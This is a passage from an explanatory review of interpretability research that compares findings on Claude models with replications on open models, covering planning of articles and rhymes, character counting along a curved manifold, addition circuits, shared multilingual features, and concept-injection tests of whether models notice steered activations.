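Both conditions require an intervention. Many earlier studies only trained a probe to predict a later word from the activations, which Hanna and Ameisen consider too weak a test of planning. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but needs no plan. They repeated one such study, in which models continue a children's story by introducing an animal. For Llama 3 8B and some of the Qwen3 models, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different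 animal. The models switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Planning is easiest to test when the model has to look only one word ahead. A LessWrong discussion of the Haiku study, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, gives an example that the paper omits. Asked what you call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To write "An", it must already have selected a word that starts with a vowel.

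Hanna and Ameisen tested this on five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Of the 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the "an" cases are the better test. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models did better, but only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the "an" cases.

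In the 14B model's attribution graph for this prompt, features for accounting and "accountant" activate features that promote the correct article. Setting such planned-word features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had previously gotten right. Where they had wrongly written "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, presumably because a model can write the more common article without planning the next word.

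The "accountant" direction might produce the effect simply because it overlaps with the direction for "an". To test this, the researchers repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed. Most of the effect disappeared, so it depends mainly on the intermediate features for the article.

The smaller models could work out the answer even when they chose the wrong verb. In a similar task about animals leaving, they wrote "there are 1 dog". When the researchers supplied the correct verb, every model gave the correct number.

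In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart" and, at the end of the question, steered the model from one answer to the other. In all 23 models, this made the article that fits the new noun, "a" or "an", more frequent. The result doesn't contradict the failures of the small Qwen3 models, because they measured a shift in how often each article appeared, not whether the model reliably chose the right one. Their prompts also began with two worked examples, one for each article, and they kept only questions that small models could answer.

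The researchers tried a harder prompt on Gemma 3 27B: "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" Steering from 3 towards 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When the researchers supplied the word "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1". Steering must therefore have changed the planned number as well as the verb, at least on this prompt. On most of the other prompts, steering rarely changed the number.

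### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

To test longer-range planning, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics. Qwen3 14B completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme, and smaller models did worse.

Attribution graphs for the larger models showed a circuit that mostly becomes active late in the second line. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14B model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. These features made the model attend back to the end of the first line, which brought forward features for the sound "-ayed". When the researchers suppressed the end-of-line features, larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time, even on couplets they had rhymed before.

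The researchers then tested forward planning by changing the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original sound's features by −3 and added those for a different sound, taken from a random couplet, at 7 times their strength in that couplet. The 8B and 14B models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is a clear effect given that the 14B model normally rhymes only 60% of the time.

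The test found little evidence of backward planning. The researchers took two versions of the second line, one the model had written with steering and one without, and removed the last word from each. They then had the model complete both lines while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had built the steered line to suit that rhyme, the rhyme should have been more likely after that line than after the other, but it was about equally likely after both.

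Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They collected 1,050 first lines from ten groups of rhyming words and computed a steering vector like the persona vectors described earlier. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they used

v = 1.5 × (average activation at the end of "-ight" lines − average activation at the end of "-ing" lines)

and added it at a single token, usually the last word of the first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes.

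Maar and colleagues test backward planning by removing the first line, the steering and the last word of the second line. For example, the model might receive only "And stood for years, enduring every" and have to finish it. If it often writes "trick", or another word that rhymes with the missing first line, then the second line leads towards that rhyme. Every model did this more often than chance. Lines written with steering led towards the new rhyme about as strongly as normal lines led towards the original one. They conclude that planning starts in models with 1 billion parameters.

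Both studies included the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3, so the disagreement probably comes from the tests. Maar and colleagues' test can pick up even a slight tendency in the line. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it finished the line, which could have hidden a small contribution from the words already there. They also selected rhyme features with a rule that misses some of them, so part of the old rhyme may have remained. The average that Maar and colleagues used doesn't depend on finding the right features.

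The results are compatible if models prepare only the last few words. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme from the first line into the second, but usually affect the next word only near the end of the line. In some couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that promote a specific word, such as "night", before the model writes "in the night". When they steered ordinary stories with such features, the larger models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase around the word. But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context to it.

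Haiku's carrot couplet also changed only towards the end, since both versions begin "His hunger was". The poems with "green" are better evidence that Haiku plans whole lines. Anthropic could measure this more systematically by having Haiku finish its own lines without seeing the first line, as Maar and colleagues did with the open models.

### The carrot couplet in Gemma 2 2B

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B the carrot prompt used with Haiku. Gemma produced the line "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

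The researchers counted a feature as evidence of planning only if it passed two checks. First, its direction had to promote a specific later word. Second, subtracting that direction had to change the next token and at least one token in between, and remove the later word from the output. No feature passed both. The features for "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote the word, so the researchers concluded that Gemma had improvised.

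This result comes from a single prompt, and the checks test for a plan to write a particular word. A plan to end on a particular sound might fail them. The circuit contained features for sounds such as "et", so the result doesn't rule out the kind of planning that Maar and colleagues found.

Nainani and colleagues did find planning when the same model wrote code. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. After the list's name, the model wrote a comma, which it needed only because it was going to specify that element. Suppressing a feature that promoted the later "1" made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. On other tasks, and sometimes at the next token of the same task, the model improvised.

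All three studies of open models found cases where an early representation determines a later word and also changes the words before it. Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen agree that this ability grows with model size. Chat training also seems to help. Maar and colleagues found stronger effects in chat models, and Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 2 2B also planned, but less successfully. It is still unclear how much of a line the planned rhyme affects.

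### A word or a sound, and where it is stored

In Haiku, the researchers found features for specific words at the newline between the two lines. Most open models differ on both points.

Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by steering at the last word of the first line, but steering at the newline worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Published dictionaries show the same contrast. A feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night" is also active on the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second line, where no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not on the newline.

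Haiku may also store the rhyme at the last word. Anthropic's researchers did not analyse that position, so their result shows only that the newline matters. When Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma 3 27B from attending to just the last word or just the newline, it could still plan the rhyme using the other. Blocking both harmed its rhyme planning much more.

Whether a model plans a specific word or just a sound may depend on its size. Maar and colleagues tried to steer models towards one of two rhyming words, "light" or "night", over the other. This changed the probability of the target word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may become more common in larger models such as Haiku, though Anthropic hasn't disclosed Haiku's size.

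### How Haiku counts the characters in a line

Emails, code and scanned documents often have lines of limited length. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to compute how many characters the line already has, how long lines in the text usually are, and whether the next word will fit. This is hard because the model receives tokens without their character counts.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Haiku predicts line breaks. They rewrapped prose at 28 maximum line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku could usually predict the breaks at any of these widths.

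In one example, lines can have at most 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". The word would take up ten characters with its space and full stop, so Haiku predicts a line break. If the next word should be "tin" instead, it fits and Haiku writes it.

The researchers found ten features that track the current character count, each active over a limited range. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. The ranges get wider at higher counts, and they overlap, so two features are usually active at once.

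They also averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variation between these averages, which lay along a twisted curve (a one-dimensional manifold) that resembles a helix. Such a curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct while using only a few dimensions. On a straight line, 150 counts would either be too close together to distinguish or need very long vectors, and giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions.

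The curve also makes it easy to compare the current line's length with the width of earlier lines, which Haiku stores on a second, similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads then attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined output gives a precise estimate of the characters left. Later in the model, this estimate and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

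When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count within the six-dimensional space, Haiku changed its prediction of where to break the line. They also used their understanding of the counting heads to create an illusion. Some of these heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in some records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break.

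### The same curve in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the curve in seven open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the character count. The table gives the layer where the probe worked best and its R² (1 would be a perfect prediction). The last column shows how much of the variation between average activations lies in three directions.

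| Model | Best layer | R² | Variation in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The main finding held. In the models where the probe worked well, the averages followed a smooth curve in a few dimensions, often with a clear helix. Published dictionaries for Llama and Gemma 2 also contained features tuned to particular positions. One Llama feature was most active at about 62 characters, and one Gemma feature at about 69. A small set of such features reproduced most of the curve.

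GPT-2 was the exception. Even its largest version predicted the line break correctly only 19.7% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia 410M. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that training data matters more than size for this task.

The layers are harder to compare. In Haiku, a linear probe already reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, whereas the best layer in the open models ranged from 3 to 18. Haiku's best layer may come well after layer 1, though, because Gurnee and colleagues found that its representation of the count became sharper over the following layers. Layer numbers also mean little without the model's depth. Layer 5 is still early in Llama, which has 32 layers, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many Haiku has.

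The lower R² values may reflect a real difference between the models, since no open model matched Haiku's result at any layer, but the experiments also used different texts. R² depends on how the character counts are distributed, and text wrapped at one width has a different distribution from text wrapped at 28 different widths. Repeating the open-model experiment with Anthropic's range of widths would remove this problem. It might also explain why three directions were enough in most open models when Haiku needed six.

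Sinii and Balagansky did not test whether the open models use the curve. Gurnee and colleagues had done this for the model they studied by changing the count. The test matters because a probe can find information that a model never uses, as the story experiment with animals showed. Gurnee and colleagues have published attribution graphs of a line-break prompt for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, which would be a good starting point for such a test.

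Both groups also found that position features are easy to misinterpret. Sinii and Balagansky report that automatic labels often failed to describe what these features do. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after measuring their activity on specially wrapped text.

### Addition: a lookup table or a helix?

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One uses features such as "add something near 36 to something near 60" to estimate that the answer is near 92. The other works out the last digit with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5. Combining the estimate with the last digit gives 95.

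Features like the one for 6 and 9 work like entries in a table of memorised sums. Haiku also uses the 6 and 9 feature beyond simple arithmetic. For example, it was active when Haiku predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began publication around 1960. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

Researchers studying open models have described addition very differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. With only one circle, the representation of a number n would be

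h(n) = n × u + cos(2πn/10) × v + sin(2πn/10) × w

where u, v and w are fixed directions. The first term grows with the number. The other two go once around a circle for every ten, so all numbers with the same last digit share a point on the circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that models add two numbers by combining their helices, which is like adding angles on a clock face. On the circle for the last digit, 36 is six-tenths of a turn and 59 is nine-tenths. They add up to one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5, the last digit of 95. The straight part of the helix shows roughly how large the answer is.

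Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* found similar circles in Llama 3.1 8B when the model works out which month comes six months after August. Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February.

Haiku may add in a different way, but the tools could also produce this difference. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because their training rewards them for preserving information with few active features but not for preserving geometry. Suppose a model stores the last digit as a position on a circle. A transcoder can represent this with ten features, one for each digit. This loses no information, but the graph then looks like a table of separate cases and no longer shows that 6 lies between 5 and 7, or that addition is a rotation.

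Attribution graphs make this more likely because each covers only one prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 36 and 59, but a rotation that works for all numbers is visible only across many sums. The studies that found circles compared many numbers.

Line counting in Haiku is good evidence that the two descriptions can be compatible. Gurnee and colleagues found ten separate features and one continuous curve in the same model, and showed that the features approximate the curve. They first understood the task through the features and found the geometry only after further work. No comparable analysis connects Haiku's addition features to a helix, so compatibility is the more likely explanation for addition but has not been established. Each description may also be partly right, with numbers stored on a helix and an MLP layer computing the sum case by case.

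An outsider could test this on Llama 3.1 8B, since researchers have already found the circles there and Llama Scope includes transcoders for the model. If attribution graphs of Llama's additions showed lookup-table features like Haiku's, the tools would be enough to explain the difference. Anthropic's staff could also look for a helix in Haiku's activations.

To find a word that rhymes with "bent", open models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a few for "-ent" itself. Here too, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues can't yet tell whether the models really combine these features or the transcoder has split a single representation into pieces.

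### Features shared between languages

Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs had the same overall structure. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features represented the language. Of the 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

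They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time, although the new features had to be about four times their normal strength before the answer changed. English is still something of a default in Haiku, since its shared features for largeness connect more strongly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

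There is less evidence from open models, but it supports the same conclusion. In the circuit-tracer experiment described earlier, suppressing Gemma's Spanish features changed the language of a sentence about Michael Jordan but not the sport it named. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have also published a graph of Gemma 2 2B finding the opposite of "petit". Making English and Chinese versions and counting the features the graphs share would give a figure to compare with Haiku's 20 out of 27.

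Hanna and Ameisen found a mixture of languages in Qwen3 when they tested its use of Spanish articles ("el" and "la"). When asked in Spanish for the sea animal with eight tentacles, the model should write "el" before "pulpo" (octopus). The features for the planned noun were active on the English word, although English nouns have no grammatical gender. Qwen3 may rely on English here, or the features may be shared between languages and look English only because most of the texts used to label them were in English.

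The Spanish test otherwise failed. Qwen3 had few features for the planned noun, changing them had little effect, and no model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen3 isn't strong enough in Spanish, so a more multilingual model would be better to compare with Haiku.

### The findings compared

| Finding | Closed model | Open models | Same or different? |
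|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses a rhyme early | Haiku: a specific word, at the newline | Usually a sound, at the last word of the first line; also at the newline in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Same in outline, different in detail |
| The line leads up to the rhyme | Haiku: yes, in the published examples | Yes in one study of 23 models; little sign of it in Qwen3 couplets; none in Gemma 2 2B on the carrot prompt | Disputed, probably because of the tests |
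| The article fits the planned noun | Claude: "An" before "astronomer" | Qwen3: reliable only at 14B; steering shifts the article in all 23 models | Same |
| Character counts lie on a curve | Haiku: six dimensions, already clear after layer 1 | Mostly three dimensions, clearest at layers 3 to 18; weak in GPT-2 | Same shape; the difference in layers is uncertain |
| Addition | Haiku: lookup-table features | Numbers on a helix, added like angles | Different, probably because of the tools |
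| Languages share features | Haiku: 20 of 27 features active in three languages | Gemma: language and topic are separate; Qwen3: English features active in Spanish | Probably the same, but little tested |

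## Repeating the test of whether a model notices an injected concept

Language models learn from human writing about thoughts and feelings, so they can talk convincingly about their own thoughts whether or not they have access to them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested for such access by adding a known concept to Claude's activations and asking whether it noticed anything. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the concept and named it correctly about 20% of the time. Results on open models range from no successes to detection in more than half of answers. Some researchers argue that the test only measures how easily a model says "yes" when its activations are disturbed.

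### How Lindsey injects a concept into Claude

To get a direction for the word "bread", Lindsey gives Claude the request "Tell me about bread" and records the residual stream at one layer, at the token just before the answer. The direction is

v = activation for "bread" − average activation for 100 other words.

Lindsey starts a new conversation by telling Claude that an interpretability researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half the trials. After a pre-written "Ok" from Claude, the researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Lindsey adds v, multiplied by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8, to the residual stream at the layer v came from, starting at the line break before this question and continuing to the end of Claude's answer. This is ordinary steering, except that Lindsey tells Claude it may happen.

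Claude Sonnet 4 then judges the answer, which has to meet four criteria:

- It says that there is an injected thought.
- It names the right concept or a closely related one.
- It reports the thought before mentioning the concept.
- It is coherent.

The third criterion excludes cases where Claude could have worked out the answer from its own words. For example, when "amphitheaters" was injected in a late layer, Claude denied detecting anything, began describing its mental state, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then said that something was odd.

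Lindsey used 50 words and ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength. Opus 4.1 did best when the concept was injected about two-thirds of the way through the model, at strengths of 2 and 4. A rate of 20% in 50 trials means 10 successes, so the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. Choosing the best of many settings also tends to make the reported rate a little too high. At low strengths Claude usually noticed nothing, and at high strengths the concept dominated its answer. For example, with "vegetables" injected, Claude wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

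None of the released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded most often, and among the other versions success had no clear link to general ability. Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" versions, which were post-trained differently to minimise refusals. Some of these often reported injected thoughts when nothing had been injected, but others did better than the released versions of the same models. Base models reported injected thoughts fairly often whether or not there had been an injection, so they showed no ability to tell the difference.

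Claude might report a thought only because doing so lets it talk about the concept. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that let Claude talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of trials. Opus 4.1 detected random directions much less often. It detected none until they were as long as a concept direction at strength 8, and then it detected only 9 in 100. The words it gave for them, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no obvious pattern.

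Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and that models usually fail. The results may depend heavily on the prompt, and models never encounter such injections in training or normal use. Claude often adds that the thought feels intrusive or unnatural, but the experiment can't show whether these descriptions are true. The Claude versions also differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why some do better than others.

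### Two tests of Llama 3.1 405B

In 2026, an independent researcher tried the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, as the closest open match to Claude Opus. The researcher injected two of Lindsey's concepts, love and text in capital letters, at layer 84 of 126, about two-thirds of the way through. None of the 400 trials met all four criteria, and 80 trials without an injection produced no false alarms. At low strengths, Llama wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of gibberish. Trying strengths in between, and layers 70, 90 and 100, made no difference.

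The researcher lists several weaknesses in the test. Llama ran at reduced numerical precision (8 bits per number) to fit on affordable hardware, which may have disturbed its activations. The two concepts may be unusually hard for Llama, and the injection code was not Anthropic's. The researcher still leans towards thinking that Claude's post-training gives it an ability Llama lacks.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) got a different result with the same model. They injected 821 concepts at every tenth layer from 20 to 90. At layer 30, Llama reported an injected thought in 31.7% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 12.9%. The rates were lowest at layers 70 and 80, where detection fell to 4.3% and correct naming to 0.7%.

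The first researcher had tested only layers 70 and above. Injecting a concept two-thirds of the way through the model worked best in Claude, but that is probably one of the worst places to inject it in Llama, so the null result provides little evidence about whether Llama can notice concepts injected at earlier layers.

The 12.9% isn't directly comparable with Claude's 20%. Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of their rates, whereas Lindsey counted them as failures. They also told their judge to be very lenient, and it would accept "weather" for "lightning".

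### Detecting a concept without naming it

Lederman and Mahowald also tested Qwen3 235B, which reported an injected thought more often than Llama did, in up to 53.9% of coherent answers. But it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Lederman and Mahowald ran only 30 trials without an injection on Qwen and 50 on Llama. Having no false alarms in 30 trials is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%.

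When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. It was one of the two most common answers from the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 in trials with no injection. The other wrong answers were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things, with no apparent connection to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it.

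They think the correct answers come mainly from the steering, not from detection. To test this, they stopped the injection at the end of the question, before Qwen began to answer. Qwen was about as likely as before to report an injected thought, but for injections from layer 50 onwards it mentioned the right concept much less often. With injection at layer 35, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer and correct ones about 43 words in, which also suggests that the steering takes time to override the default guess.

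In another experiment, they replaced the pre-written "Ok" with the concept itself, so that Qwen seemed to have said "Bread" for no reason. This raised correct naming at layer 35 from 6.1% to 23.8%, while detection rose by at most 11 percentage points at any layer. The same replacement without an injection still produced no false alarms, so an odd word in the conversation isn't enough to make these models report an injected thought.

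Claude's successes may also depend on steering, because Lindsey's injection continued throughout the answer too. Lindsey considers the initial detection more interesting than naming the concept, since a steered model would naturally talk about the concept. Stopping the injection before Claude answers would show how much of Claude's 20% success rate depends on steering, but only Anthropic can run that test.

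### The circuit behind detection in Gemma 3

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, whose advisers included Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They chose this model largely because the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders were available for it. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. At an injection strength of 4, Gemma reported an injected thought in 39% of trials, with no false alarms.

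They found two kinds of features that affect the answer. "Gate" features promote the answer "No" and are active when there is no injection. "Evidence carriers", in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger and suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and different concepts activate different ones. For example, injecting "granite" activates features for geological terms. The small effects of many carriers can together suppress the gates enough for Gemma to stop answering "No".

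Interventions support this account. When the researchers reset the 200 strongest gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into a run with no injection made Gemma report a thought in up to 25.1% of cases. Removing the effect of the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activation of the most important gate.

The base version of Gemma reported injected thoughts in about 40% of trials with or without an injection, so it couldn't tell the two apart. Claude's base models had failed in a similar way. Macar and colleagues compared the published training snapshots of OLMo 3.1 32B to find out which part of post-training makes the difference. The model couldn't detect injections after fine-tuning on example answers, but it could after the next stage, DPO (the preference training also used for the Llama auditing game).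 The researchers got the same effect when they applied DPO themselves, even to a base model that hadn't been fine-tuned on example answers. The subject of the training data made little difference, but the model had to learn from comparisons between better and worse answers.

Training a model to refuse requests can also hide this ability. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals and injected concepts at a strength of 2. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, the share of trials in which Gemma both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector that, when added to Gemma's activations, raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train the vector, with no false alarms. A low score on an open model may therefore reflect how its developer trained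 it to talk about itself, rather than what it can detect.

### Does injection just push a model towards "yes"?

An injection disturbs everything the model computes afterwards. If that makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions in general, it could pass the detection test without noticing the concept. Lindsey checked this by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The injections did not make it say "yes" more often.

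*Introspection or entropy?*, a 2026 test of 14 open models, argues that counting answers is too crude a check. If we consider only "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

where d is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is −5 for the detection question and −12 for "Is the Earth flat?", and that an injection adds 5 to both. The probability of reporting an injected thought rises from 0.7% to 50%, while the probability of saying that the Earth is flat rises from 0.0006% to 0.09%. Someone who counted answers would see a large effect on the first question and none on the second, although the injection changed both scores equally.

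It is therefore better to compare the changes in d. Averaged across the 14 models, d changed by almost the same amount on the detection question as on factual ones, though some models changed much more on the detection question and others much more on the factual ones. Injection also tended to weaken confident answers, whether "yes" or "no", so answers to questions with an obvious "yes" often moved towards "no". The author suggests that injections make models less certain in general, and that this looks like detection because a model's normal answer to the detection question is "no".

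In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found an even closer match in Llama 3.1 8B. In the strongest case, an injection moved d by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes correlated at 0.999. For this small model, a general shift towards "yes" fully explains the apparent detection.

The evidence from larger models is less one-sided. Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's check on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B and found few extra "yes" answers to unrelated questions. One exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which a steered Qwen said "yes" 22.7% of the time, perhaps for the same reason that it tends to guess "apple". They also estimated the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the middle layers by applying the model's final conversion into word scores there.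 On unrelated questions, injection mostly left the probability of "yes" unchanged or lowered it. On the detection question, it often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no", even in trials where the model eventually answered "no".

This seems to contradict the results from the 14 models, which also included Qwen3 235B. But those results came from the final output, and Lederman and Mahowald's check on unrelated questions used only the ten concepts that each model detected most often. The 14-model test also covered seven depths and five strengths per model, so an effect that exists at only a few of them could be lost in the average.

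Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen questions closer to the original, which kept the wording about 50% of trials but asked about something impossible. At one of the best settings for detection, in 29% of coherent answers Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands, and in 16% it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates show that part of the effect is a bias towards "yes" created by this kind of prompt, but they were lower than the rate at which Qwen reported injected thoughts at the same layers.

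They also gave Qwen a transcript of the test on another model and asked whether that model had an injected thought, while injecting a concept into Qwen itself. At many injection layers, Qwen answered "yes" about the other model as often as it did about itself. At some early layers, it answered "yes" much less often about the other model. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald interpreted this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that equally long prompts about Qwen itself also gave low rates at those layers. However, a shorter prompt about another model still often gave lower rates than the original question.

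**Opposite directions.** If some concepts just happened to point towards "yes", reversing a direction that led Gemma to report a thought should have the opposite effect. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and injected the difference between them, first in one direction and then in reverse. In 23% of pairs, Gemma reported a thought both times. This rules out a single "yes" direction as the whole explanation, but not the possibility that any large disturbance makes Gemma less likely to answer "no".

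The gate circuit leaves the same question open. Many gate features are active around negative answers to questions in ordinary text, so suppressing them might make Gemma less likely to answer "no" to any question. Measuring the same gates while asking Gemma whether the Earth is flat would help separate the two explanations.

Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one it was. Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%). When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, it identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%). Neither test had a yes-or-no answer, so a general preference for "yes" can't explain the results.

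Llama succeeded only when the injection was in the first few layers, where the model has hardly begun to process the text. An injection there may work much like an odd word in the sentence, so this is better evidence that Llama can locate a disturbance than that it can observe its own thoughts. The test would be worth repeating on Claude, with injections at the layer that gave Lindsey the best results.

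The test of 14 models also checked whether it mattered which concept the question named. Its author injected one concept, such as "masquerades", and asked about another, such as "oceans". The change towards "yes" was about as large as when the question named the injected concept, and no model showed a significant difference. The author counts this as evidence against introspection, but Lederman and Mahowald would expect the same result from a model that detects a disturbance without knowing its content. They and the author disagree mainly about whether that kind of detection counts as introspection.

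### Thinking about a word on request

Another of Lindsey's tests does not use self-reports. The researcher tells Claude to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it, and then measures how closely the activations during the sentence line up with the direction for that word.

All the Claude models represented a word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to think about it, most represented it more strongly than unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to a direct instruction. In Opus 4.1 the representation of the word faded before the last layer, but in the Claude 3 models it was still present there.

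A 2026 replication on Gemma 3 27B found a weaker version of the same effect. Finding the effect is not surprising, since even the least capable Claude models had shown it. The difference in strength is harder to interpret, because how closely two directions typically line up varies from model to model. Lindsey also notes that the test may not require introspection, since a model may simply attend more to a word in the prompt when the instructions make it seem important.

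### What differs between Claude and the open models

These are the main results for detecting a concept and for both detecting and naming it:

| Model | Detects | Detects and names | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | at least 20% | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B, best layer for each rate | 53.9% of coherent answers | 13.9% of coherent answers | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, layer 30 | 31.7% of coherent answers | 12.9% of coherent answers | 0 of 50 |
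| Llama 3.1 405B, layers 70 to 100 | not comparable | 0 of 400 in the main test | 0 of 80 |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2, refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

Large open models, like Claude, report an injected thought much more often when there is one than when there isn't. How much of this is a bias towards answering "yes" is uncertain for both. Lindsey's check on Claude counted answers rather than comparing scores, so it can't rule out the kind of shift found in the smaller models.

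Claude's advantage is that it meets all four criteria at once. Qwen detected far more concepts than it could name, while Opus 4.1 both detected and named the concept in about a fifth of all trials, counting incoherent ones in the total. Even this may not reflect a difference in what the models can do, because Gemma reached a similar rate once the researchers removed its refusals, though this also caused some false alarms. A fair comparison would use the same concepts and the same judge, search all layers of each model, and stop the injection before the answer begins.

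## Working out why a result differs between models

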